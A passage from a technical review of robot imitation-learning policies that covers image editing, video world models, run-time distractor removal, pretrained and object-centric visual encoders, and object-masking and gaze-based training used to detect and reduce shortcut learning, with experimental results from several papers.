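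If an edit changes which action is correct, the edited example needs a new action label. In *RoboCurate*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) edit an opening image, use a video model to generate a new demonstration from it, and use another network to infer the robot's actions from the video. These actions can be wrong, so the researchers replay them in a simulator and discard examples in which the simulated arm moves differently from the one in the video.

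A policy pretrained only on real data and fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations succeeded in 15.4% of attempts on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. Adding the generated data raised this to 22.7%, and filtering raised it to 29.3%. With 1,000 demonstrations, filtering made almost no difference (34.0% without it and 34.6% with it). The replay checks the arm's motion, but not whether the hand would have held the object.

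Testing a policy on edited images is less demanding than retraining it on them, because test images don't need a recorded correct action. For example, an engineer can move a cup in an image and check whether the gripper's aim follows the cup.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar and colleagues used edited images to predict how much each of twelve changes to a room would lower a policy's success rate. The changes were three colours of light, three colours of table, four distractors, a person standing close to the table, and a different table height. The researchers trained two diffusion policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations of a real arm grasping objects on a pink table. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of attempts under ordinary conditions. For each change, an editing model produced four versions of each of 100 opening images, and a vision-language model picked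 the best version or rejected all four.

The method measures how unfamiliar an edited image is to the policy, rather than comparing actions. It uses the features that the policy computes before it generates an action. An image's score is the average distance from its features to those of the most similar training images. A threshold converts the scores into a predicted success rate. Since the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is the score that 35% of ordinary held-out images exceed. If 80 of 100 edited images score above it, the predicted success rate is 20%.

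The researchers then recreated all twelve changes in the laboratory and ran each policy at least 20 times under each. The predicted and real rankings of the changes correlated at 0.8 and 0.7 for the two policies, and the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points. With 20 trials, chance alone can produce an average error of up to about 9 points, so 10 points is close to the best this experiment could have shown, while 19 is well above it. Some of the correct predictions were not obvious. A change of a few centimetres in table height cut one policy's success to about 10%, but a person beside the table made little difference.

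Majumdar and colleagues also applied the same score to real photographs of the changed scenes. The rank correlations were 0.6 and 0.8, and the average errors were 20 and 21 points, so predictions from the real photographs were no better than those from the edited images. This suggests that the edits were not the main source of error, although they had only about 20 real photographs per change.

An unfamiliarity score can predict failure without showing which cue the policy follows. It may also fail to detect a shortcut. For example, if a policy uses the bowl's position to reach for the cup, it would miss the cup when the bowl is moved. The score might hardly rise, because a counter with a cup and a bowl on it still looks familiar.

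The predictions can still guide data collection. The researchers recorded about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three changes with the worst predictions, which were blue light, a blue table and the new table height. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations raised success under those conditions by a factor of two to seven. Success also rose by a factor of two to five under the other light and table colours, for which they had recorded no new demonstrations. They did not compare this with fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it's unclear how much the predictions contributed.

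### Letting the policy act in a generated video

Testing a policy on a single edited image shows only its first reaction. A world model, here a video model that predicts camera images from the robot's movements, can generate what the cameras would see next. The policy then acts on those images, which makes the test closed-loop.

Choromanski and colleagues built such a system from Google's Veo 2 video model and tested versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. They edited the opening image to include a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. The policy then acted in the generated video for eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. To check the results, the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran the policy on the real robot.

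For the best policy, the system correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, which is encouraging but imprecise, because four unrelated pairs of numbers reach a correlation that strong, in either direction, about 14% of the time. The ranking error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error is the average, across conditions, of the largest real difference in success between each condition and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. It would be 0.06 if the simulator swapped two of four conditions whose real success rates were 12 points apart and made no other mistakes.

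The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so the system is better at ranking changes than at predicting success rates. The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana, which suggests that it chose the wrong object rather than grasped poorly.

Several teams have since built similar evaluators. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, tested seven versions of π0.5 that cleared a table. Their video model also works in reverse, inferring actions from its own images. If the policy commanded actions $a_i$ and the images imply actions $\hat a_i$, the error over a chunk of $l$ steps is

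$$U = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \lVert a_i - \hat a_i\rVert$$

The system stops the run when $U$ exceeds a threshold, because the video no longer shows what the policy told the robot to do. When the policy acted on the generated images, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.984 on the familiar task and 0.870 on a version with swapped destinations. That version looked the same as the original, so the result provides no evidence about edited backgrounds or objects. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) tests whether its video model preserves physical behaviour when objects or backgrounds look different.

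Open-loop video tests can't measure a policy's reaction to an edit. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, but the video model received each policy's complete action sequence in advance. Changing the wallpaper in such a test wouldn't change the actions, because the policy would never see the new wallpaper.

World models can also show failed actions as successes. *ProWorld* (2026) describes generated videos in which the robot misses a grasp but still lifts the object. This error would be particularly misleading in shortcut tests, where a gripper that closes on empty air beside the bowl might appear to pick up the cup.

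In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar bias in models that predict a robot's chance of success. After extra training on the official data, a model still scored 80% of action sequences that had failed in LIBERO above 0.5, the cut-off for predicted success, and it distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. Training on altered demonstrations with verified outcomes lowered that share to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In the run they examined most closely, it also raised the share of real successes that the model rated as failures from 31% to 38%.

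*DreamTrue* (2026) reports that such invented successes are most visible where the real success rate is low. Its own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. But good agreement on familiar policies may not carry over to a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a policy may be ranked wrongly if it reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video model.

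### Choosing which edits to train on

Random edits can waste training on changes that the policy already handles. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, use a trained policy's own reactions to choose the examples. Their method, Counterfactual Nuisance Behaviour Cloning (CFNBC), starts from pairs of images that show the same moment with and without a nuisance, such as a new table colour, a different shadow or an irrelevant object. The right action is the same for both images in a pair, so any difference between the policy's two predictions is unwanted. The method averages this difference over the sampled moments $\mathcal{T}$ of a short stretch of a demonstration and calls it action drift:

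$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \big\lVert N(a_t^{\text{nuisance}}) - N(a_t^{\text{clean}})\big\rVert$$

Here $N$ rescales each part of the action so that, for example, large joint movements don't outweigh small gripper movements. D'urso and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks: passing a cube between two arms and stacking one cube on another. Their ACT policies succeeded in 96% and 90% of ordinary attempts, but in 30% and 32% on average across 22 nuisance conditions. Conditions with more drift tended to have higher failure rates, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95. The method calculates drift from demonstrations, so it can find these weaknesses without running the policy in the changed scenes.

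Choosing the examples with the most drift may select many copies of the same problem. CFNBC therefore also compares how the predicted actions change. It looks for a set $R$ of at most $K$ examples that represents as many kinds of reaction as possible:

$$\max_{|R|\le K}\;\sum_{i} w_i \max_{j\in R} A(r_i, r_j)$$

The vector $r_i$ summarises how the policy's actions change for candidate $i$, $A$ measures how similar two such changes are, and $w_i$ can give more weight to candidates with high drift. Suppose that among 100 equally weighted candidates, 60 make the gripper veer left, 30 make it close early and 10 make it stop, and that $A$ is 1 for the same reaction and 0 otherwise. Two examples of veering left score 60, whereas one of veering left and one of closing early score 90.

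The researchers then fine-tuned each policy on the selected images, labelled with the demonstrator's original actions. The table gives average success rates (%) over the 22 conditions they chose the examples from, and over new variants with different colours, shadows and distractors. Comparisons with equal budgets used 20 examples for passing and 30 for stacking.

| Added examples | Passing: same conditions | Passing: new variants | Stacking: same conditions | Stacking: new variants |
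|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2 | 32 | 4 |
| Random, equal budget | 56 | 11 | 60 | 42 |
| Highest drift, equal budget | 74 | 32 | 63 | 44 |
| CFNBC, equal budget | 96 | 57 | 76 | 48 |
| 500 random | 100 | 90 | 89 | 57 |

Careful selection clearly helps when examples are hard to obtain. On stacking, however, most of its advantage over random selection disappears in the new variants, and 500 random examples do best throughout. The choice of candidates also limits what the method can repair, because it can't select a kind of change that nobody generated. The results are averages over three training runs, and D'urso and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

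The nuisances came from simulators that render the scene exactly, not from a generative image editor. With generated edits, drift would also include the policy's reaction to any editing flaws.

Pakdamansavoji and colleagues tested generated edits on a real robot. Their system, NICE, removes distractors, gives them new textures or replaces them with other household objects. They fine-tuned π0 on four skills, such as stacking and moving objects, using four training sets that all included the same demonstrations without distractors. They then tested each version in 216 scenes with up to 16 distractors.

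| Additional training data | Success | Collision with a distractor | Reached for the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Real scenes with 8 distractors | 53% | 22% | 16% |
| Edited versions of those scenes | 64% | 15% | 10% |
| Real scenes at every level of clutter | 65% | 27% | 14% |

The policy trained on edited scenes did about as well as the one trained on many more real scenes, and it collided with distractors less often. With 216 attempts per policy, its 11-point gain over the policy trained on unedited scenes is unlikely to be chance, but the improvements in collisions and wrong-object errors are borderline. The training sets also differed in size, with 54 examples per skill in the edited set, made from nine real layouts, so some of the gain may come from training on more cluttered images. The edits did not move the targets, which may be why this policy did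 worse at simple picking (67%) than the policy trained on the most real data (80%).

### Editing the camera image while the robot works

A robot can also remove distractors from its camera image before passing it to the policy, which needs no retraining. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) use a vision-language model to identify objects irrelevant to the instruction, then blur each one in turn. If blurring an object changes the predicted movement by more than 2 mm on average, an inpainting model replaces the object with plausible background.

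Without distractors, the policy Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of attempts. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success by 40%. The selective edits restored it to the normal level, but removing every irrelevant object did not. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training scenes contained clutter, so an image with every irrelevant object painted out resembled them less than a cluttered one did. OpenVLA's success fell from 100% to 60% with distractors, and both selective and complete removal improved it.

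*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* describes a later system that removes all objects on a list of likely distractors from the camera image, while protecting the target, the destination and the robot. In a simulated scene with 18 objects resembling the target spoon, it raised π0's success from 43.0% to 77.5%. The distractors were still on the table, so at least the failures that editing prevented must have been caused by the distractors' appearance, not by collisions with them. Run-time editing is therefore useful as a closed-loop diagnostic as well as a remedy.

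The system takes about five seconds to prepare a clean background and reuses it for the rest of the attempt, so the policy sees an outdated scene if someone moves a distractor. On another task, putting a carrot on a plate, the edited images consistently gave worse results than the originals.

Removing an object from an image can also remove information the robot needs to interpret an instruction, as *IA-VLA* (2025) warns. If the robot has to take "the cup next to the bowl", for example, the bowl must stay in the image. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) points out that an object that is irrelevant to one task may be a hazard in the next. Rather than edit images, *StageCraft* (2026) makes small changes to the real surroundings when a vision-language model predicts that the distractors will cause trouble.

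### Checking that the intended change caused the effect

If the policy's action changes after an edit, the edited object may not be the reason. In the clutter-removal experiment, for example, success was 77.5% when the researchers filled the gaps with realistic background but 56.5% when they used a flat average colour. Both fills hid the distractors, so the 21-point difference came from how the gaps were filled.

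Edits can also change too little. Majumdar and colleagues found that their lighting edits altered colours but not shadows, which a real lamp would have changed too. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues widen the outline of a removed object so that its shadow disappears with it. Their edited images generally matched closely with 100 photographs taken after physically removing one object.

Controls can catch many of these errors. In the kitchen test, they might look like this:

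| Possible error | Control | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of the editing | Erase the bowl and have the editor paint the same bowl back in the same place | The action changes |
| Accidental changes elsewhere | Copy back the original pixels outside the bowl and its shadow | The effect shrinks |
| A missing or leftover shadow | Edit only the shadow | The action changes |
| An unfamiliar layout | Move an object that never predicted the action by the same distance | The aim shifts as much as it does for the bowl |
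| Random variation in the policy | Run the policy repeatedly on the original image | The actions differ as much as they do after the edit |

Octo's sampled actions differ even when the image is the same, so random variation matters for the 2 mm threshold that Hancock and colleagues use.

Edits in opposite directions can separate the bowl's influence from the traces of editing. Suppose the engineer moves the bowl 10 cm to the right in one copy of each photograph and 10 cm to the left in another. The gripper's aim shifts by $\Delta_R = +5$ cm and $\Delta_L = -7$ cm, with positive numbers meaning right. If both edits leave similar traces, then

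$$\text{effect of the bowl} = \frac{\Delta_R - \Delta_L}{2} = 6\text{ cm}, \qquad \text{effect of the editing} = \frac{\Delta_R + \Delta_L}{2} = -1\text{ cm}$$

For every 10 cm the bowl moves, the policy's aim moves 6 cm in the same direction, which corresponds to a weight of 0.6 on the bowl. A general measure of change such as action drift would not show that the aim follows the bowl, because it discards direction.

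As with masking, a change in a single predicted action may not show how the whole attempt will turn out. An engineer can reduce this uncertainty by editing images from several stages of the task, especially just before a grasp, and then rebuilding a few of the edited scenes with real objects. The engineer could also test whether the edits can detect a known shortcut by comparing policies trained with the bowl in its fixed place and with it placed at random, as proposed for checking saliency maps.

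## Pretrained and object-centric visual encoders

An engineer can change the encoder, the part of the policy that turns images into features, instead of editing the training images. An encoder trained from scratch on 50 demonstrations has only the demonstrator's movements to learn from. A pretrained visual representation comes from a network already trained on a large image collection, showing cups on many surfaces and in different lighting. Engineers often freeze this network so that robot training can't alter it, then train a smaller policy on its features.

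Pretrained visual features may resist shortcuts for two reasons. Many correlations that hold in a single laboratory don't hold across a large image collection, so the features for a cup may stay much the same when the tablecloth changes. A frozen encoder also can't overfit to the quirks of the demonstrations.

But the network also learns to represent tablecloths, bowls and brake lamps from the same photographs, and freezing it preserves those features too. In the kitchen demonstrations, a frozen encoder might supply the positions of both the cup and the bowl. Training the policy still requires choosing a weight $w$ for the bowl's position, and every value of $w$ fits the data.

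The background can also cause failures when it isn't a shortcut. Many policies receive a single global vector for the whole image. Suppose this vector is the average of 196 patch features, and a tablecloth fills 147 of the patches. A new tablecloth then changes three quarters of the features being averaged, even if the cup's patches barely change. The policy was not trained on such vectors, so it can fail even though the old tablecloth never predicted any action. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) cites work that found a related weakness in vision transformers, whose summary vector relies on background content and generalises poorly when the usual pairing of objects and backgrounds changes.

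### Encoders that outline objects

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) made an early large comparison in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They trained policies on 15 frozen encoders for ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They then tested the policies with changed lighting or textures, or with one, three or nine added objects.

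Four of the encoders were designed for robotics, and some of their training data showed people handling objects. These encoders often did well in the training scenes, but the best of them ranked only seventh overall. The success rate with one of them fell from 39.9% to 6.6% when the scenes changed.

Vision transformers whose attention outlined objects more accurately tended to be more robust, although they had not been trained to outline objects. Burns and colleagues measured this accuracy with the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the attention and the object divided by the total area they cover together. For these networks, the index predicted robustness much better than accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, or a preference for shape over texture.

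The researchers also tried two encoders as starting points for ACT on a real arm that had to pick up a screwdriver. After they moved the screwdriver and changed the direction of the light, the policy with the better-segmenting encoder succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and the one with a robotics encoder in none. This agrees with the simulations, but chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time.

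### Learning which patches to use

If the global vector contains too much background, the policy could learn which patches to include. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, keep the encoder frozen and add one trainable attention layer, AFA, after it:

$$\text{AFA}(q, F) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(F W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V$$

The rows of $F$ are the patch features, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, and $d_k$ is the length of the query $q$. The query is a vector learned from the error in the predicted actions, and it stays the same for every image. If the cup fills 4 of 196 patches, and the softmax input for each of those 4 is 5 higher than for the rest, the cup gets 76% of the weight, compared with 2% in a plain average.

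Tsagkas and colleagues tested 14 encoders on ten simulated tasks with 25 demonstrations each. In familiar scenes, the pooling method AFA raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%. Under new lighting and table textures, it outperformed the global vector and two other pooling methods for 11 of the 14 encoders, and in some cases tripled the success rate. For two of the exceptions, CLIP and a classifier trained on labelled images, the global vector worked best. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute this to training objectives that emphasise the image as a whole.

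They also trained a real arm to put a small box in a tin can, using 60 demonstrations without distractors. An attempt earned half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it. Over 20 attempts per condition, the policy with the global vector scored 87.5% in familiar scenes and 17.5% with up to seven household objects on the table. With AFA, the scores were 85.0% and 75.0%.

AFA clearly reduced the harm from unfamiliar objects, but those objects were absent from the demonstrations, so the policy could not have learned them as shortcuts. If a bowl had always stood beside the box during training, a query that selected the bowl could have reached the same training error as one that selected the box.

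In the simulated tests, encoders with more attention on the robot and the task objects tended to do better in altered scenes (a correlation of 0.81). AFA's weights are better evidence than most attention maps because they set each patch's share of the vector the policy receives. However, a patch on the box may still carry information about the table.

AFA has done less well on harder tasks. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies*, tested it on six simulated tasks that are long or place objects in widely varying positions. Its success rate was close to zero with a frozen encoder and averaged 36.0% with a fine-tuned one, about the same as the 35.7% for spatial softmax, which outputs the average location of each feature. The test scenes resembled the training scenes, so these results don't contradict AFA's robustness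 to distractors. They suggest that choosing among frozen features is not enough when those features lack something the task needs.

### How slots divide an image

AFA condenses the image into one vector. An object-centric encoder outputs several, ideally one for each object. The most common method, slot attention, works like this:

1. A vision network, usually frozen, turns the image into patch features.
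2. The encoder creates a fixed number of slots, often ten. Each is a vector that starts as a random draw from a learned distribution.
3. The slots compete for each patch. A slot's share depends on how well its query matches the patch's key.
4. Each slot becomes an average of the patches' values, weighted by its shares.
5. The encoder repeats steps 3 and 4, typically three times in all.

The share of patch $j$ that goes to slot $k$ is

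$$\alpha_{jk} = \frac{e^{\,q_k\cdot k_j/\sqrt D}}{\sum_{l} e^{\,q_l\cdot k_j/\sqrt D}}$$

where $q_k$ is the slot's query, $k_j$ is the patch's key and $D$ is their length. The sum runs over the slots, which is what creates the competition. In ordinary attention, each query spreads its own weight over the patches, so ten queries could all concentrate on the cup. Here, if a patch on the cup scores 2 with one slot and 0 with two others, the first slot gets 79% of it and the others 11% each. Repetition sharpens the division, because a slot that has absorbed some of the cup's patches then matches the rest of them better.

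Training requires no object labels. A decoder reconstructs the patch features from the slots alone, which rewards grouping patches that belong together. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (2025) describes a version for video, in which the decoder reconstructs the image instead and another network processes the slots between frames. Starting each frame from the previous frame's slots helps an object stay in the same slot.

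The policy receives all ten vectors, including the slots for the background and the distractors, usually along with the robot's pose and the instruction. None of the vectors has a label such as "cup".

### Lighting, texture and distractors

Two papers from the same laboratory compare slots with global features and with dense features, which give the policy a separate vector for every patch. They are *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025) and *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026). Both studies froze every encoder and trained policies on ten tasks from the MetaWorld simulator. The table gives success rates (%) in altered scenes.

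| Encoder | Features | Distractors | Textures | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Dense | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| DINOv2 | Global | 11 | 3 | 39 |
| DINOv2 | Dense | 39 | 27 | 52 |
| Theia | Dense | 65 | 28 | 48 |
| DINOSAUR, slots trained on photographs | Slots | 21 | 48 | 71 |
| DINOSAUR, slots trained on robot video | Slots | 46 | 36 | 65 |

The slot encoders process DINOv2's patch features, so comparing the photograph-trained slots with dense DINOv2 comes closest to isolating the effect of the slots. Those slots raised success by 21 points under new textures and 19 under new lighting, but lowered it by 18 with distractors. Training the slots on robot video more than made up that loss, but somewhat reduced success under new textures. Theia, which combines features learned from several vision models, did best with distractors. The researchers suggest that Theia benefits from CLIP, a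 model trained to match images with text, which may help a policy ignore irrelevant patches.

Most of these numbers appear in both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the simulated results. The papers also disagree about which DINOv2 features work better. The 2025 paper reports only global features because they "always" did better, while the 2026 paper reports only dense features because they consistently did better. This choice greatly affects the measured advantage of slots under new textures, which is 45 points over global DINOv2 and 21 over dense DINOv2.

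In separate real-robot experiments in 2025, Chapin and colleagues trained a low-cost arm on five household tasks with 30 demonstrations each. They then measured its success rate over 10 attempts per task in each condition.

| Encoder | Familiar scenes | Distractors | Textures | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 8 | 22 | 32 |
| DINOv2, global | 22 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Theia | 32 | 32 | 28 | 22 |
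| VIDEOSAUR, video slots trained on robot data | 72 | 24 | 50 | 58 |

VIDEOSAUR did best in every column except distractors, where its success rate fell by two thirds and Theia's did not fall. The 2026 tests used a larger arm and four tasks, with 12 attempts per task. Policies using slots trained on robot video succeeded in 56% of attempts in familiar scenes, 37% with distractors and 44% with new textures. No policy using a global or dense encoder exceeded 15% in either altered condition, so in these tests slots also helped with distractors.

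### Small objects and crowded scenes

Slots help only if they follow the objects the robot has to handle. In a simulated task of putting a small cube on a shelf, slots trained on photographs gave 20% success and Theia 55%. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the cube was too small for the slots to segment, but left this for future work. In an assembly task with a larger part, the slots gave 90% success and Theia 36%.

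Distractors cause trouble when there are more objects in view than slots. In one simulated scene, the slot that held the hammer also included a brown box. Because a slot is a weighted average, its vector mixed the two objects in proportion to their weights, and the policy no longer received a clean description of the hammer.

In 2026, Chapin and colleagues varied the number of slots from 4 to 20 and trained a new policy for each. Success with distractors rose from 34% with 4 slots to 60% with 20, but success in familiar scenes fell from 76% with 10 slots to about 61% with more. In simple scenes, the extra slots split objects into parts, and the policy has to learn which parts matter.

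When every distractor has a slot, the policy also receives a vector for every distractor. Separate slots keep information about a box out of the hammer's slot, but the policy can still act on the box. In the kitchen demonstrations, the bowl's slot could even make the shortcut easier to learn, because it gives the policy the bowl's position directly.

Separating objects isn't sufficient for control either. The researchers used a segmentation model to cut out each object, then encoded the cut-outs with DINOv2 without including their locations. Policies trained on these encodings failed to learn the tasks. They attribute the failure to the missing locations and the unstable outlines.

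### A perfect slot with the wrong colour cue

Imagine a flawless encoder that gives the cup one slot and the bowl another. Each slot lists the object's position, its shape $h$ (1 for a cup, 0 for a bowl) and its colour $c$ (1 for red, 0 for blue). In every demonstration, the person picks up a red cup that stands near a blue bowl. The policy gives each slot the score

$$(1-w)\,h + w\,c$$

and reaches for the position in the slot with the higher score.

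| Scene | Cup's score | Bowl's score |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations: red cup, blue bowl | 1 | 0 |
| Test: blue cup, red bowl | $1-w$ | $w$ |

A policy with any value of $w$ from 0 to 1 picks up the cup in every demonstration, so you can't tell from the training data whether a policy uses shape or colour. In the test scene, any policy with $w$ above 0.5 picks up the bowl. The encoder's slots are clean and its positions are exact, so the shortcut is in how the policy uses the contents of a slot.

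Hiding whole objects during training, as Park and colleagues did in Atari games, could weaken a policy's reliance on the bowl's position. It would not separate the cup's colour from its shape, because hiding the cup's slot removes both. The mask search of de Haan and colleagues has the same limitation unless colour is a separate input. Removing colour from every slot would fix this example, but the policy could then not follow an instruction such as "pick up the red cup".

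### The cost of too much invariance

Discarding information can also make a robot less precise. Many encoders learn to ignore a 2 mm shift, which is irrelevant to recognising a cup but may decide whether a robot succeeds in inserting a pin into a hole.

In *Robot-DIFT*, Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026) say that such tasks need "correspondence sensitivity", meaning that small changes in position that call for different actions should produce distinct, local changes in the features. As a rough check, they compared the features at five points on the same object using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two features point in exactly the same direction. The average similarity was 0.78 for DINOv3 and 0.72 for SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but 0.48 for their own encoder, Robot-DIFT.

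Robot-DIFT starts from Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose internal features preserve fine spatial detail. The original network, kept frozen, processes noisy images, while a copy learns to produce matching features from clean ones. At the same time, the copy trains on robot demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ measures how much the copy's features differ from the original's. Its weight $\lambda$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001 over the first half of training, so the copy stays close to the original at first and adapts to robot data later. After this training, the robot uses only the copy, which needs one pass per image.

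Deng and colleagues tested the encoders with the same policy design on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 attempts per task. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Encoder | Drawers | Buttons | Insertion | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 61 | 47 | 6 | 27 |
| DINOv2 | 66 | 48 | 8 | 28 |
| Original diffusion features | 85 | 69 | 20 | 38 |
| DINO adapted to robot data | 82 | 76 | 20 | 40 |
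| Robot-DIFT | 80 | 91 | 46 | 49 |

Robot-DIFT's advantage is largest on tasks where alignment matters most, and it has no advantage on drawer tasks. On a real arm, it inserted a pin in 35% of attempts, compared with 5% for DINOv2. It matched DINOv2 at sorting cups (55% each) and did slightly worse at opening a lid (55% against 60%).

Some of the detail that DINOv2 seems to lack is present in layers that policies don't usually use. On ten long LIBERO tasks, success with DINOv2 rose from 58% with one layer to 83% when the policy combined four. Success with the diffusion features rose from 76% to 91%. So the problem lies partly in the encoder's training objective and partly in how the policy uses the features.

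Pooling can also lose spatial precision. Chen and colleagues found that spatial softmax beat other pooling methods on three short tasks, but not when a robot had to hang a tool on a frame. Their camera images were 84 pixels wide, and the encoder reduced them to a grid of 3 by 3 cells. If such an image covers 42 cm of table, each cell covers 14 cm. Spatial softmax succeeded in 7 of 150 attempts (4.7%), average pooling in 11 (7.3%) and no pooling in 13 (8.7%), though these differences could be due to chance. Applying spatial softmax to earlier, finer layers as well raised success to 11.3%, and combining the layers with attention raised it to 14.0%.

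Distractors can also distort the locations that spatial softmax computes. If a feature responds equally to a red cup on the left and a red box on the right, its average location is the empty space between them. This may help explain why spatial softmax did worse than the plain global vector in altered scenes for all but three of the encoders Tsagkas and colleagues tested.

To improve precision, Wang and colleagues' FocusPool applies attention to an intermediate layer, repeatedly updating its query using the robot's pose and the features gathered so far. On their six simulated tasks, it averaged 52.7%, compared with 36.0% for fine-tuned AFA. In a real-world task of assembling small blocks into a giraffe, it succeeded in 65% of attempts, compared with 35% for spatial softmax. But the gripper's position influences which patches the policy uses, so FocusPool offers no protection against the pose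 shortcut. Wang and colleagues note that policies may rely on the robot's state in tasks where objects hardly move between demonstrations.

### Less visual sensitivity, but not fewer shortcuts

The evidence so far suggests that these encoders mainly make a policy less sensitive to certain changes in appearance. The comparisons of AFA and slots tested policies with changed textures and lighting or added objects, but did not train them on data where these features were made to predict the action. A policy can therefore pass all of these tests and still follow a cue that accompanied the right action throughout training.

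The choice of pretrained network can affect which cue a policy follows. In the cup-and-towel test by Gerigk and colleagues, SmolVLA followed the misleading cues far less often than a version with an older vision-language model. But the two models process both language and images differently, so better visual features may not be the reason. In the bookshelf task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, by contrast, the improvement came from rebalancing the demonstrations.

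A direct test could reuse the coloured cups. Researchers could train one policy on each kind of feature (global, dense, AFA and slots) with each colour tied to one side, then swap the colours and record which side the robot chooses. Training a second set of policies with both colours on both sides would show whether any remaining errors come from the colour cue or from a lack of skill.

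## Training policies to attend to the intended cues

A good encoder can give the policy separate positions for the cup and the bowl, but demonstrations in which the two always stand together can't settle which position to use. Dai and colleagues explain why with a linear policy. Stack the inputs from every recorded moment into a matrix $X$, and let $W^*$ be the weights that describe the demonstrator's behaviour. If some inputs are perfectly correlated, there are non-zero weights $V$ for which $XV = 0$, so

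$$X(W^* + V) = XW^*$$

In the kitchen demonstrations, the inputs are the cup's position $c$, the bowl's position $b = c - 20$ and the constant 1. The demonstrator reaches for the cup, so $W^* = (1, 0, 0)$. Adding $V = (-1, 1, 20)$ gives $(0, 1, 20)$, a policy that reaches 20 cm to the right of the bowl. In every demonstration $V$ contributes $-c + b + 20 = 0$, so the two policies act identically. They differ only when the bowl moves relative to the cup. More demonstrations with the same layout would not distinguish them, because $V$ would contribute zero in those too.

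Training therefore needs information beyond the demonstrated actions to favour a policy that uses the intended cue over one that uses a shortcut. This information could be a record of where the demonstrator looked, a list of the objects that matter, or a list of changes that should not affect the action. A higher success rate doesn't show that the information changed which cue the policy uses, so the best evidence is again a cue-conflict test.

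### Hiding whole objects at random

Park and colleagues introduced object-aware regularization (OREO) in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. The method needs no extra information from people. A network first learns to compress the demonstration images by replacing the features at each location with the nearest of 512 learned vectors. Locations that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same vector. While the policy trains, OREO repeatedly picks about half of these vectors at random and blanks every location that uses them, so whole objects disappear together.

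On 27 Atari games with the previous action displayed, OREO raised the mean score from 73.2% to 105.6% of human performance. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain in the mean. Blanking random square blocks, without regard to objects, raised the mean to 91.7%, achieving more than half of OREO's gain.

OREO pushes a policy to use every object, including irrelevant ones. If training hid the cup and the bowl equally often, a linear policy would give them equal weight. This is better than following only the bowl, but the gripper would still shift when the bowl moved. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify cause and effect.

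### Following the demonstrator's gaze

An eye tracker can record which parts of the scene the demonstrator looks at. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, turn these recordings into a map $g$ for each image, with a bright spot at the current gaze point and fainter spots at points from nearby frames. They then add a second term to the usual cloning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert \phi(\psi(o)) - g \big\rVert^2$$

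Here $\psi(o)$ is the last feature map of the image network, $\phi$ converts it into a map of how active the network is at each location, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. The loss is lower when the network is most active where the person looked. The trained policy runs without an eye tracker.

The researchers recorded people playing 15 Atari games and compared gaze, OREO and the two combined. The first two columns of numbers show the average gain in score over plain cloning. The last column, based on their scores for each game, shows the average share of its score that each policy lost when the images displayed the previous action.

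| Training method | Gain, ordinary images | Gain, previous action displayed | Score lost to the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | – | – | 30% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31% |
| Gaze | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |
| Gaze and OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% | 24% |

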